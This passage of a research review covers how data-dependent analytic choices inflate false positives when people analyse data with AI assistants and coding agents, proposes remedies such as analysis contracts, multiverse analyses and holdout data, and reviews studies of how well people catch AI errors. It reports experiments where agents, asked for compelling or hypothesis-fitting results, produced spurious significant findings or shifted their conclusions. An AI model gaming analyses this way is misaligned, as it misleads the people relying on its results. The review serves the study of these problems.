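Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, gives a constructed example. A health insurer has introduced a rule that certain scans need approval in advance, and wants to know whether it has reduced unnecessary imaging. An analyst goes through four versions of the analysis with an AI assistant:

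| Version | Estimated reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scans before and after the rule | 3% | Not significant |
| Also adjust for age and sex | 5% | 0.08 |
| Also leave out emergency scans | 7% | 0.03 |
| Also leave out people who weren't insured throughout | 9% | 0.01 |

A result is conventionally called significant if its p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if the rule had no effect) is 0.05 or less. The team reports only the 9% figure.

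Each change has a good reason. For example, the rule doesn't cover emergency scans, so it makes sense to leave them out. Someone who checked the final code would find sensible filters and correct arithmetic, but no sign that the simplest version had produced no significant result.

### The garden of forking paths

A result can be misleading in this way even if the analyst ran only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a researcher who expects Democrats to do better at maths problems about health care and Republicans at problems about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher tests whichever group shows the pattern, but would have run a different test if the data had come out differently.

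Gelman and Loken write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. They distinguish several situations, including these:

- *Fixed choices*, T(y; φ): the researcher settles φ before seeing the data.
- *Forking paths*, T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one test, but the choices depend on the data.
- *Fishing*: the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

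An ordinary p-value assumes that the analyst would have made the same choices whatever the data showed. When the choices depend on the data, a problem known as "forking paths", the p-value is too small even if the analyst ran only one test. In that case the trace contains no discarded tests that could reveal the problem.

Ashton uses the term *invisible forking* for trying many versions of an analysis with AI without keeping track of them. A new version takes seconds instead of hours, so people try more. The assistant doesn't mention how many came before, and the conversation makes each new version feel like an improvement on the last. Ashton also says that no record of the versions exists unless the analyst makes one. That depends on the product, since many chat tools save conversations, but a reader of the final report still doesn't see them. Ashton's paper is an argument with examples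 and doesn't measure how often this happens.

### How quickly false positives add up

If there is no real effect, a single test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. Ten independent tests all find nothing with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

*1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40*

For four independent tests, as many as the insurer's team ran, it is about 19%.

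Different analyses of one dataset usually give less than this, because they share most of their rows. If chance makes scans look rarer in one version, it probably does so in the others too. Ten identical tests would have only a 5% chance of a false positive between them. If the ten test statistics are normally distributed and each pair has a correlation of 0.9, the chance is about 13%, and with a correlation of 0.5 it is about 29%. (It can also exceed 40% if the tests tend to go wrong on different occasions, but for ten tests chosen in advance it can't exceed 50%.)

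These calculations assume a known list of tests, but an agent can choose from a much longer list. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated trials in which nothing had any effect and asked four agents for a compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result in 54–98% of cases, with Claude Opus 5.5 lowest and GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%. In the paper's simulated employment programme, agents could choose among nine outcomes, each measured twice. Testing all 18 measures would produce at least one false positive about 60% of the time if the tests were independent, and the agents could also choose subgroups and control variables.

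The rates are probably lower for a neutral question, because asking for something compelling encourages this kind of search. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

### Same data, different answers

Teams of human researchers often reach different conclusions from the same data. In a 2018 study, 20 of 29 teams found significant evidence that football referees gave more red cards to darker-skinned players. Repeated AI analyses vary in a similar way.

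Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models analyse government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, with ten attempts at each of 48 combinations of model, prompt and settings. Even with the randomness setting at zero, identical requests could produce different results. Across the experiment, the estimated relationship between a department's number of appointments and its rate of reappointment varied in size and direction. The differences came largely from how the code prepared the data, for instance how it handled missing names. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, though, so many runs with different estimates would still have led to the conclusion that there was no clear relationship.

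A single analytic choice can account for nearly all the disagreement between analyses. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the American stock market and asked how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a median rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be true because the fund's price rose, so the same money bought fewer shares. This choice explained 95% of the variation between agents, so writing "measured in dollars" beside the answer would give a reader most of what they need to know.

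Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged. When the agents then saw five highly rated reports, 87% of those using dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. Agreement between agents can also hide alternatives. All 150 agents fitted a trend line, although 58% of the human teams in an earlier study had calculated relative changes instead. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions may have encouraged the agents to do so.

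The wording of a request also affects what an analysis finds. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses of three datasets by four models from 2025. Agents told to look for support for a hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told to be sceptical. Presenting the hypothesis as plausible made much less difference. An AI auditor rejected a third of all runs, and excluding those runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

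A prompt can change an agent's conclusions while barely changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had coding agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in two of 20 runs with a neutral prompt and in 18 of 20 when told to select results that fitted it. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the number of supporting runs rose only from three to five. Claude Code's estimates hardly moved, so a person who compared only the estimates would have missed the change in its conclusions.

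### Keeping the abandoned versions

The easiest remedy is to save every version of the analysis and show that the others exist. Beside the insurer's 9%, an interface could print "Fourth of four versions. The first found 3%, not significant." The system already has the code and results, so this requires little beyond storage and a line on the screen. But the record won't include anything the analyst tried in another tool, or tests that nobody ran.

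Readers also can't tell from a list of versions how much to discount the result. A common rule is to multiply the p-value by the number of tests, which here gives 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. This correction would be enough if the team had chosen the four versions in advance, but it had not.

For choices made by an agent, Gunsilius and colleagues estimate the correction by running the agent again:

1. Software draws many smaller random samples from the data and runs the agent's final code on each.
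2. It separates the samples where the result looks at least as strong as the original from those where it looks weaker.
3. Fresh copies of the agent analyse samples from both groups, starting from the original prompt.
4. The system counts how often they choose the original analysis in the "strong" group (*a*) and in the "weak" group (*b*).

If *p* is the original p-value, the corrected one is

*p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)*

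The p-value stays the same if the agent chooses the analysis equally often in the strong and weak samples. If *p* is 0.03 and the agent chooses the analysis in 60% of the strong samples but 20% of the weak ones, the corrected value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085, which is no longer significant.

In simulations, this brought false positives down to nearly 5%, but one simulation used at least 240 extra agent runs for each analysis. It also assumes that the person wrote the prompt without seeing any results, so it wouldn't work for the insurer, where the analyst asked for each new version after seeing the last.

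### Fixing the plan beforehand

If the team had decided at the outset to leave out emergency scans and people with gaps in their insurance, it could have reported the 9% with its p-value of 0.01. The code and data would be the same. A reader would need a dated plan to tell the two situations apart, and an interface could store that plan and show it beside the result.

Ashton proposes such a plan, the *analysis contract*, for claims about cause and effect. Before the AI runs anything, the analyst has to meet three conditions:

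1. *List what the method needs from the data.* Each requirement says what happens if the data don't meet it. For example, the analyst may have to stop, or to test how much the problem affects the result.
2. *Check the dataset against the list.* For a comparison of two groups over time, the most important check is to plot the outcome for each group and see whether they were already moving apart.
3. *Commit to one main analysis.* The analyst also writes down what would make the result untrustworthy, promises to disclose every version tried, and states whether the team has a stake in the answer.

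The contract takes time and some knowledge of the method, and it can't cover every problem in the data. Ashton also warns that an assistant may simply reassure an analyst who asks whether the data are suitable. The paper doesn't test whether contracts lead to better conclusions.

The experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues suggests that it matters who writes the plan. When Claude Code was told to find support for the hypothesis, 18 of its 20 runs supported it. In 12 of the 20, the agent wrote no rule for reaching its verdict, and Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to these missing rules. But at least six of the eight runs with a rule must also have supported the hypothesis, since only two runs in total did not. The agent wrote those rules itself after reading the instruction, so they were a weak safeguard.

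Software can keep an agent from changing the parts of a plan that matter most. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a setup that lets the agent edit the analysis but not how it is evaluated. In a study of education and wages, for instance, the agent could try different ways of adjusting for other characteristics, while the researcher tested education's effect separately.

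### Running many versions and showing the range

Another option is to run every reasonable version of the analysis, called a *multiverse analysis*. The insurer's three changes are yes-or-no choices, so there are 2³ = 8 versions, of which the analyst saw four. A *specification curve* displays the results as a row of points, sorted from lowest to highest estimate, with a grid underneath that marks the choices behind each point. If all the high estimates leave out emergency scans, a reader can see this in the grid.

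Gao and Xiao use agents to rerun published studies with different analytic choices. One agent lists the possible choices, and another rejects invalid ones before anyone sees a result. A third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviews the code. They tried it on ten papers from a management journal, with a median cost of $56 and about three hours of agent time per paper. The share of versions that supported a published conclusion ranged from 0% to 78%. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of versions with the original definition of the outcome and in 2% with another definition. An interface should name a choice like that, since readers can't see its effect in the overall percentage.

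The percentage is not the probability that a conclusion is true. It counts near-identical versions separately and leaves out any choice the agents didn't think of. Poor versions can also obscure the results of good ones. Four of the insurer's eight versions would include emergency scans, which the rule doesn't cover, so those four should count for less. Critics have called a multiverse that doesn't separate good versions from poor ones an analytic "black hole".

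### Listing alternatives beside each decision

An interface can also show the alternatives beside each analytic choice. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents a viewer that extracts these choices from the code of many analyses. In 223 analyses of the red-card data, 204 of them by AI agents, it found 317 decisions with alternatives. Only 17 of these decisions came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and genuinely split them. A list this short would fit beside an answer.

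The list of choices has to come from the code, because Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64% of the coded decisions from the AI agents' reports. The main drawback is that someone has to produce many analyses first and then check whether the software has grouped their choices correctly.

Earlier tools let readers change an analytic choice and see the text and charts update. ForkSCOPE doesn't show which way each option would move the result, so that reviewers judge the options on their merits. Whether to hide this depends on the question. For the November returns, the seller should still see both figures. The insurer's team, which may hope for a reduction, would do better to see the numbers only after choosing.

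### Room to explore

Strict plans would hinder much useful work. Someone who wants to know why returns have risen has to explore the data before they have a hypothesis to test. Gelman and Loken themselves call it "completely reasonable" for good scientists to refine their hypotheses in light of the data, and they have often done so. Gunsilius and colleagues similarly argue that agents are useful partly because they can respond to what they find.

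Labelling such work as exploratory lets people search freely while warning readers not to take the p-value at face value. The finding becomes an idea to test on other data. But the label doesn't correct the p-value, and people will soon ignore it if it appears on every answer. A label such as "Chosen after four versions; not yet tested on new data" is more informative and makes the next step clear.

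The insurer could take that step by running the fourth version, unchanged, on a later period. If it can't wait, it could set aside half of its members at the start, explore the data on the other half, and test the chosen version once on those it held back. If there is no real effect, the chance of a false positive in that final test is 5% again, however many versions the analyst tried. The smaller sample makes a real effect harder to detect, though. The system also has to keep the agent from accessing the held-back data until the analyst has settled on a version.

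## Do people catch more errors? Measures and study results

A label such as "Chosen after four versions", a list of filters, a row count or a link from a number to its source only helps readers who notice and understand it. To test whether these features help people catch mistakes, researchers have to give people analyses that contain known mistakes and record what they do. Few studies have done this for data analysis, so part of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as checking school maths or computer programs.

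### Hits and false alarms

Suppose researchers take a report with 40 correct data claims and change 10 of them so that they are false. They then ask people to flag every claim that seems wrong. Flagging one of the seeded errors counts as a *hit*, and flagging a true claim counts as a *false alarm*. One group uses display A and another uses display B, with these results for a typical person:

| | Display A | Display B |
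|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged (hits) | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| True claims flagged (false alarms) | 6 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Claims judged correctly | 32 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Flags that were justified | 8 of 14 | 9 of 24 |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.28 |

People who used display B got more hits, but they also flagged half of the true claims. Display B would look better if the researchers counted only hits. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, warns that a test that scores only hits rewards people for being suspicious. For example, someone who flagged all 40 claims without reading them would get all ten possible hits.

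*Signal detection theory*, a standard method for analysing such judgments, combines the two rates in a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve. It converts 50% to 0, 80% to 0.84, 90% to 1.28 and 20% to −0.84. For display A, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and for display B it is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. If people flag true and false claims at the same rate, d′ is 0, whatever that rate is.

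A second measure, the *criterion*, describes how readily people flag a claim. It is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed, which gives 0 for display A and −0.64 for display B. The lower value means that people with display B flagged claims more readily. Display B also made them worse at telling true claims from false ones. They caught nine false claims and flagged 15 true ones, whereas the theory predicts that people with display A would flag only about 10 true claims if they became suspicious enough to catch nine false ones.

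Extra suspicion can still be worthwhile. Display B produces one more hit than display A, but also nine more false alarms. If each false alarm takes five minutes to recheck, readers spend 45 more minutes to catch one more error. That is worthwhile if the figure decides a large order, but not if it answers a passing question. Studies should therefore report hit and false-alarm rates as well as d′.

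The share of correct judgments can hide how many errors people miss. If 10 of 40 claims are false, someone who flags only two of the false ones judges 32 claims correctly but misses eight errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that people can perform equally well with two AI advice systems but demand different amounts of evidence, and so make different mistakes. Showing more of an analysis could also change how much evidence people demand. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes that when language models review other models' work, longer traces make them more willing to reject it, even when it is correct, without necessarily making them better at spotting errors.

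*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong output, such as letting a false claim through. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, so it requires many hits and few false alarms. Not all papers define hits and false alarms the same way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. The d′ is the same under both definitions, but a high false-alarm rate means overreliance in that paper and needless suspicion in the example above.

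### Designing a fair test

The test needs correct material at every level of difficulty. Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment had no correct material, and the test of ColDeco had it only in the simple tasks. Some of the true claims should also be surprising, because otherwise people can do well by flagging whatever looks odd. In the online shop data, for instance, the United States does have 1,844 times as many visits as Colombia.

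The seeded errors should resemble mistakes that models make. Researchers could plant ten errors in a data analysis, two each of misread questions, misread columns, wrong calculations, omitted filters and misreported results, and see which kinds a display exposes. It is best to insert the errors with ordinary software after the model has answered. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reports that a model told to state a falsehood refused all five times, and its explanation sometimes gave the planted error away. In the same study, a model given both a draft and its source corrected every planted error in all 15 runs. A participant who can paste the material into a chatbot may therefore score well without checking anything.

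One person's 40 judgments are far too few to compare two displays. By a standard approximation, the difference of 0.40 between the d′ values above has a standard error of about 0.79. An 80% chance of detecting it would take around 30 people per display, or more if they differ a lot in ability. If someone catches all ten errors, d′ is infinite because z of 100% is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of erroneous claims, which makes the hit rate 10.5/11, or 95%, and to adjust the false-alarm rate the same way.

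Errors are also likely to be rarer in real reports than in a test where a quarter of the claims are false, so a good test result doesn't guarantee a good result at work. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 claims are false and people flag at the same rates as with display A. They would flag 16 false claims and 196 true ones, so only 8% of their flags would be correct. Most people would soon start flagging less, and would then catch fewer of the false claims.

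### Evidence with and without warnings

Law and colleagues come close to such a test in two experiments on their method of linking claims to a reference table. They recruited people online whose work involves data analysis and showed each person ten statements about the shop data. One group saw only the statements, another also saw four commented pieces of Python code with their output, and the third saw the statements with citations, a panel showing the filters and results behind each claim. Everyone rated how accurate each statement seemed, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

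In the first experiment, with 90 people, all ten statements were true. The average rating was 0.93 without an explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with citations. Both kinds of explanation made people more willing to believe true statements, but the ratings would have been the same if people believed any statement with a technical panel beside it.

The second experiment had 90 new participants, and four of the ten statements were false. Two misreported a correct result and two rested on an analysis without the necessary filter. The averages were:

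| | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of true statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy of false statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Difference | −0.52 | 2.37 | 4.96 |
| Reliability of the chatbot | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| Own understanding of its steps | 0.97 | 1.90 | 1.77 |

People with citations rated true and false statements almost five points apart on a seven-point scale. But the citation display marked every false claim in red, along with the part of the panel that contradicted it, while the code display marked nothing. Someone in the citation group could give perfect ratings by calling the red statements inaccurate, without reading any filters. We therefore can't attribute the 2.20-point difference between the code and citation groups on false statements to provenance. The red marks may account for some or nearly all of it.

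People in the code group also had to search for the relevant lines among four pieces of code that covered all ten claims, while the panel contained only the steps behind one claim.

The red marks were always right because the researchers knew where the errors were. A real checking agent would sometimes be wrong, and its marks could mislead people, as the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study may have done. A better experiment would have four groups, one for each combination of code or citations with or without marks, and would make some of the marks wrong.

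The comparison between code and no explanation is easier to interpret because neither display marked errors. Code lowered the average rating of false statements from 1.63 to 0.03, even though 16 of the 30 people who saw it had little or no coding experience. They may have learned more from the printed output than from the code. An average of about 0 could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half were sure the statements were true and half were sure they were false. Law and colleagues collected ratings, not decisions, so their results don't give hits, false alarms or d′.

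### Explanations, links and contradictions

People also have to catch errors that no software has marked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this with factual questions, not data analyses. They asked 308 American adults eight questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI assistant invented for the experiment answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to websites, some with both and some with neither. Participants could click on the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

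If rejecting a wrong answer is a hit and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm, the published averages give these rates:

| | Neither | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| False alarms | 32.8% | 21.8% | 26.6% | 20.1% |
| d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The d′ values are low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. A negative value means people rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. These values come from group averages, so they are only a rough guide.

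Explanations lowered both hits and false alarms, so they mainly made people accept more answers, right or wrong. Links alone raised hits by ten percentage points and lowered false alarms by six, both improvements, but people with links still accepted 68% of the wrong answers. Adding an explanation to the links brought hits back down to 23.1%. The explanations that data analysis chatbots add to their results could have the same effect.

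Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link to the evidence. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes it roughly half. Readers could have caught this with one simple division. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues didn't vary consistency deliberately, and the three questions may have been easier for other reasons. Printing a numerator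 and denominator beside a percentage gives people a chance to notice an error, but many will still miss it.

### Clearer steps

People might catch more errors if the explanation were easier to follow. The ten business users in Virk and Liu's first survey missed serious flaws despite the warnings, the bonus and having to restate the AI's method in their own words. One task asked for the spending and prices that would maximise sales, but the AI considered only values the company had already tried. Nobody objected, although spending more on advertising than before is an obvious idea.

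Virk and Liu had two theories about why this happened. People might overlook a decision in the middle of a paragraph, or they might not think of an alternative to it. In a second survey, 18 new participants saw four analyses split into clearly separated steps and four that also listed two alternatives under each step.

Separate steps clearly helped people catch only one flaw. The AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this with separate steps, four of nine with steps and alternatives, and five of ten in the first survey. A difference as large as eight versus four would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

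When shown the alternatives, people found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks, but they did better with steps alone on three others. Where the alternatives seemed to help, people found flaws other than the ones the alternatives addressed, so the lists may just have prompted them to think harder. Many of the alternatives were technical, such as a different formula for a model's average error, and one marketing manager complained that they focused too much on methodology. But a seller can judge an alternative such as "count different products" without knowing statistics. Every analysis in both surveys contained at least one flaw, so neither survey could measure how often people raise false alarms about sound analyses.

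*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* reported larger improvements, but the task was school maths. The study randomly assigned 125 American undergraduates to one of four formats: plain text, highlighted text that appeared one step at a time, simplified program code with the current value of each variable, or a graph with arrows between the steps. Each student checked ten solutions of four to seven steps, saying whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

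| | Plain text | Highlighted text | Program code | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Wrong step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats led to significantly more correct judgments than plain text. But nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called all of them wrong without reading them would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. The researchers accepted this imbalance to fit nine types of error into a session of 20 to 30 minutes.

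An increase in hits with the graph can still be inferred from the published figures. The hit rate was between 71% and 82% with plain text and between 84% and 95% with the graph, depending on how students judged the one correct solution. Students also identified the wrong step more often with the graph, which is hard to do just by doubting every solution. The figures don't show whether false alarms also increased.

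The statistics need some caution because the paper gives the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, finding the wrong step and time. Identical results are very unlikely for three different measures, so at least some of these figures are probably copying errors, although the results of the separate comparisons between formats do differ across the measures.

The interactive formats also added several features at once, including a summary of the problem and matching colours for each variable, so it isn't clear which of them helped. Undergraduates can solve such problems themselves and compare answers, but a shop owner can't check a total by adding up 50,000 orders in their head.

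### Trust and confidence

Ratings of trust, confidence or ease can't replace a count of the errors people catch. In Law and colleagues' second experiment, the people who best separated true from false statements rated the chatbot least reliable, having seen its errors. People with code gave the highest ratings for both the chatbot's reliability and their own understanding, so a company choosing its display by either rating would have picked code. The difference in understanding ratings between code and citations could be due to chance.

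Lower trust also doesn't guarantee that people change more of what the model wrote. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) studied scholarly editing rather than data analysis. They asked 26 NASA researchers to revise two texts that a language model had written about missions to Mars. For one text, the researchers used a chatbot whose answers linked to passages in the source papers. For the other, they used PaperTrail, which breaks the answers and the papers into single claims, matches them, and shows which claims in an answer lack support and which claims from the papers the answer leaves out.

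The researchers' average trust in the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.22 with ordinary links and 3.68 with PaperTrail, but they edited the texts about as much in both cases. The similarity between the original and revised texts, where 1 means no changes, was 0.73 with links and 0.75 with PaperTrail. Their confidence in their revisions didn't differ significantly either, and they found PaperTrail harder to use. Over half mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per text, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

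The amount of editing is a weak measure of errors caught. Correcting the size of a Mars crew from 50 to 36 in a 300-word text leaves its similarity to the original above 0.99, while someone who rewrites every sentence for style can leave the wrong number in place. The study shows that people may become more sceptical without rewriting more, but not how many errors they missed.

Trust may not follow accuracy unless people learn which answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions about subjects such as physics and probability with a language model that argued for a given answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right later persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback,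 the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to distrust the model that was always wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about sales figures rarely finds out whether the answer was correct. An interface could at least tell users when a correction affects an answer they received earlier.

Follow-up prompts can raise people's confidence even when they rarely change their answers. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered three questions each with the help of ChatGPT and then tried follow-up prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". They kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

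### Noticing, fixing and checking again

Catching an error takes several steps, and people can fail at each of them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded these steps while 36 people wrote short Python programs with an AI agent. The tasks were programming, not data analysis, but some involved similar calculations. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied tests, and in two it passed them but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

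In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose it, and a test with a cancelled charge would not.

One participant did not work on the last task, which leaves 71 cases with a hidden defect:

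| What the person did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more people fixed a defect without a targeted test, for example by reading the code, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). Nearly everyone checked something, and the largest drop came between that step and checking a risk specific to the task. Many people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the person didn't understand it. In another four, the person noticed the defect but failed to fix it.

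These failures need different remedies. An interface can suggest a specific test to someone who doesn't know what to check, and it can show the expected result beside the actual one for someone who might misread the output. After a correction, it can rerun the test that revealed the error. In a data analysis, this rerun would also guard against the fault Kazemitabaar and colleagues saw, in which the new code ignored an edited assumption. An experiment that records only whether the final result was right would count all of these cases as misses, so designers couldn't use it to choose a remedy.

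People usually didn't realize they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the program met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their rating of how thoroughly they had checked was more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed, though part of that difference may be the time spent on repairs.

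After three tasks, participants saw how their programs had done. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. The feedback may have made them more careful, but by then they also had more practice and knew that the tasks might contain traps. Any extra care may not last long. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The last result is based on only six people, so it could easily be misleading.

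People fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. A comparison of two displays therefore has to use the same seeded errors in both, since easier errors could make either display look better.

### The studies compared

Only the first five studies in the table involve data analysis. Where a cell contains several results, they follow the order of the comparison.

| Study | Task | People | Comparison | Errors caught | Confidence, trust or ease |
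|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and colleagues, second experiment | Statements about shop data | 90 | No explanation, code, citations with errors in red | Ratings only; false statements at 1.63, 0.03, −2.17 | Reliability of chatbot: 1.37, 1.80, 0.77 |
| Virk and Liu | Explanations of marketing analyses | 10, then 18 | Paragraphs, steps, steps with alternatives | Price flaw: 5 of 10, 8 of 9, 4 of 9; no sound analyses | Some were satisfied with flawed answers |
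| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Analyses in Python | 18 | Chat, Phasewise, Stepwise | Hints needed: 13, 10, 8; no sound analyses | Felt more in control with the last two |
| Ferdowsi and colleagues | Generated spreadsheet columns | 24 | With and without helper columns | No measurable gain | Helper columns rated 4.5 of 5 for seeing values |
| Xie and colleagues | Code for analyses | 12 | Commented code, diagram | Hits: 21 and 24 of 36; false alarms: 1 and 0 of 24 | Ten were more confident with the diagram |
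| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Web research by an agent | 12 | Ordinary trace, list of requirements | Hits: 13 of 24 with both; false alarms: 2 and 0 of 24 | Confidence in accepted wrong answers: 3.6, 4.8 of 7 |
| *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* | School maths | 125 | Text, highlighted text, code, graph | Wrong step found: 66%, 79%, 80%, 85% | Most satisfied with the graph |
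| Kim and colleagues, main study | Factual questions | 308 | Neither, explanation, links, both | Hits: 22%, 17%, 32%, 23%; false alarms: 33%, 22%, 27%, 20% | Confidence in answer when the AI was wrong: 4.9, 5.5, 5.4, 5.6 of 7 |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Editing research texts | 26 | Links to sources, PaperTrail | Not measured; similar amount of editing | Trust: 4.2, 3.7 of 7 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Python programming | 36 | Correct code, hidden defects, visible failures | 28 of 71 hidden defects fixed | High confidence in 34 of 43 misses |
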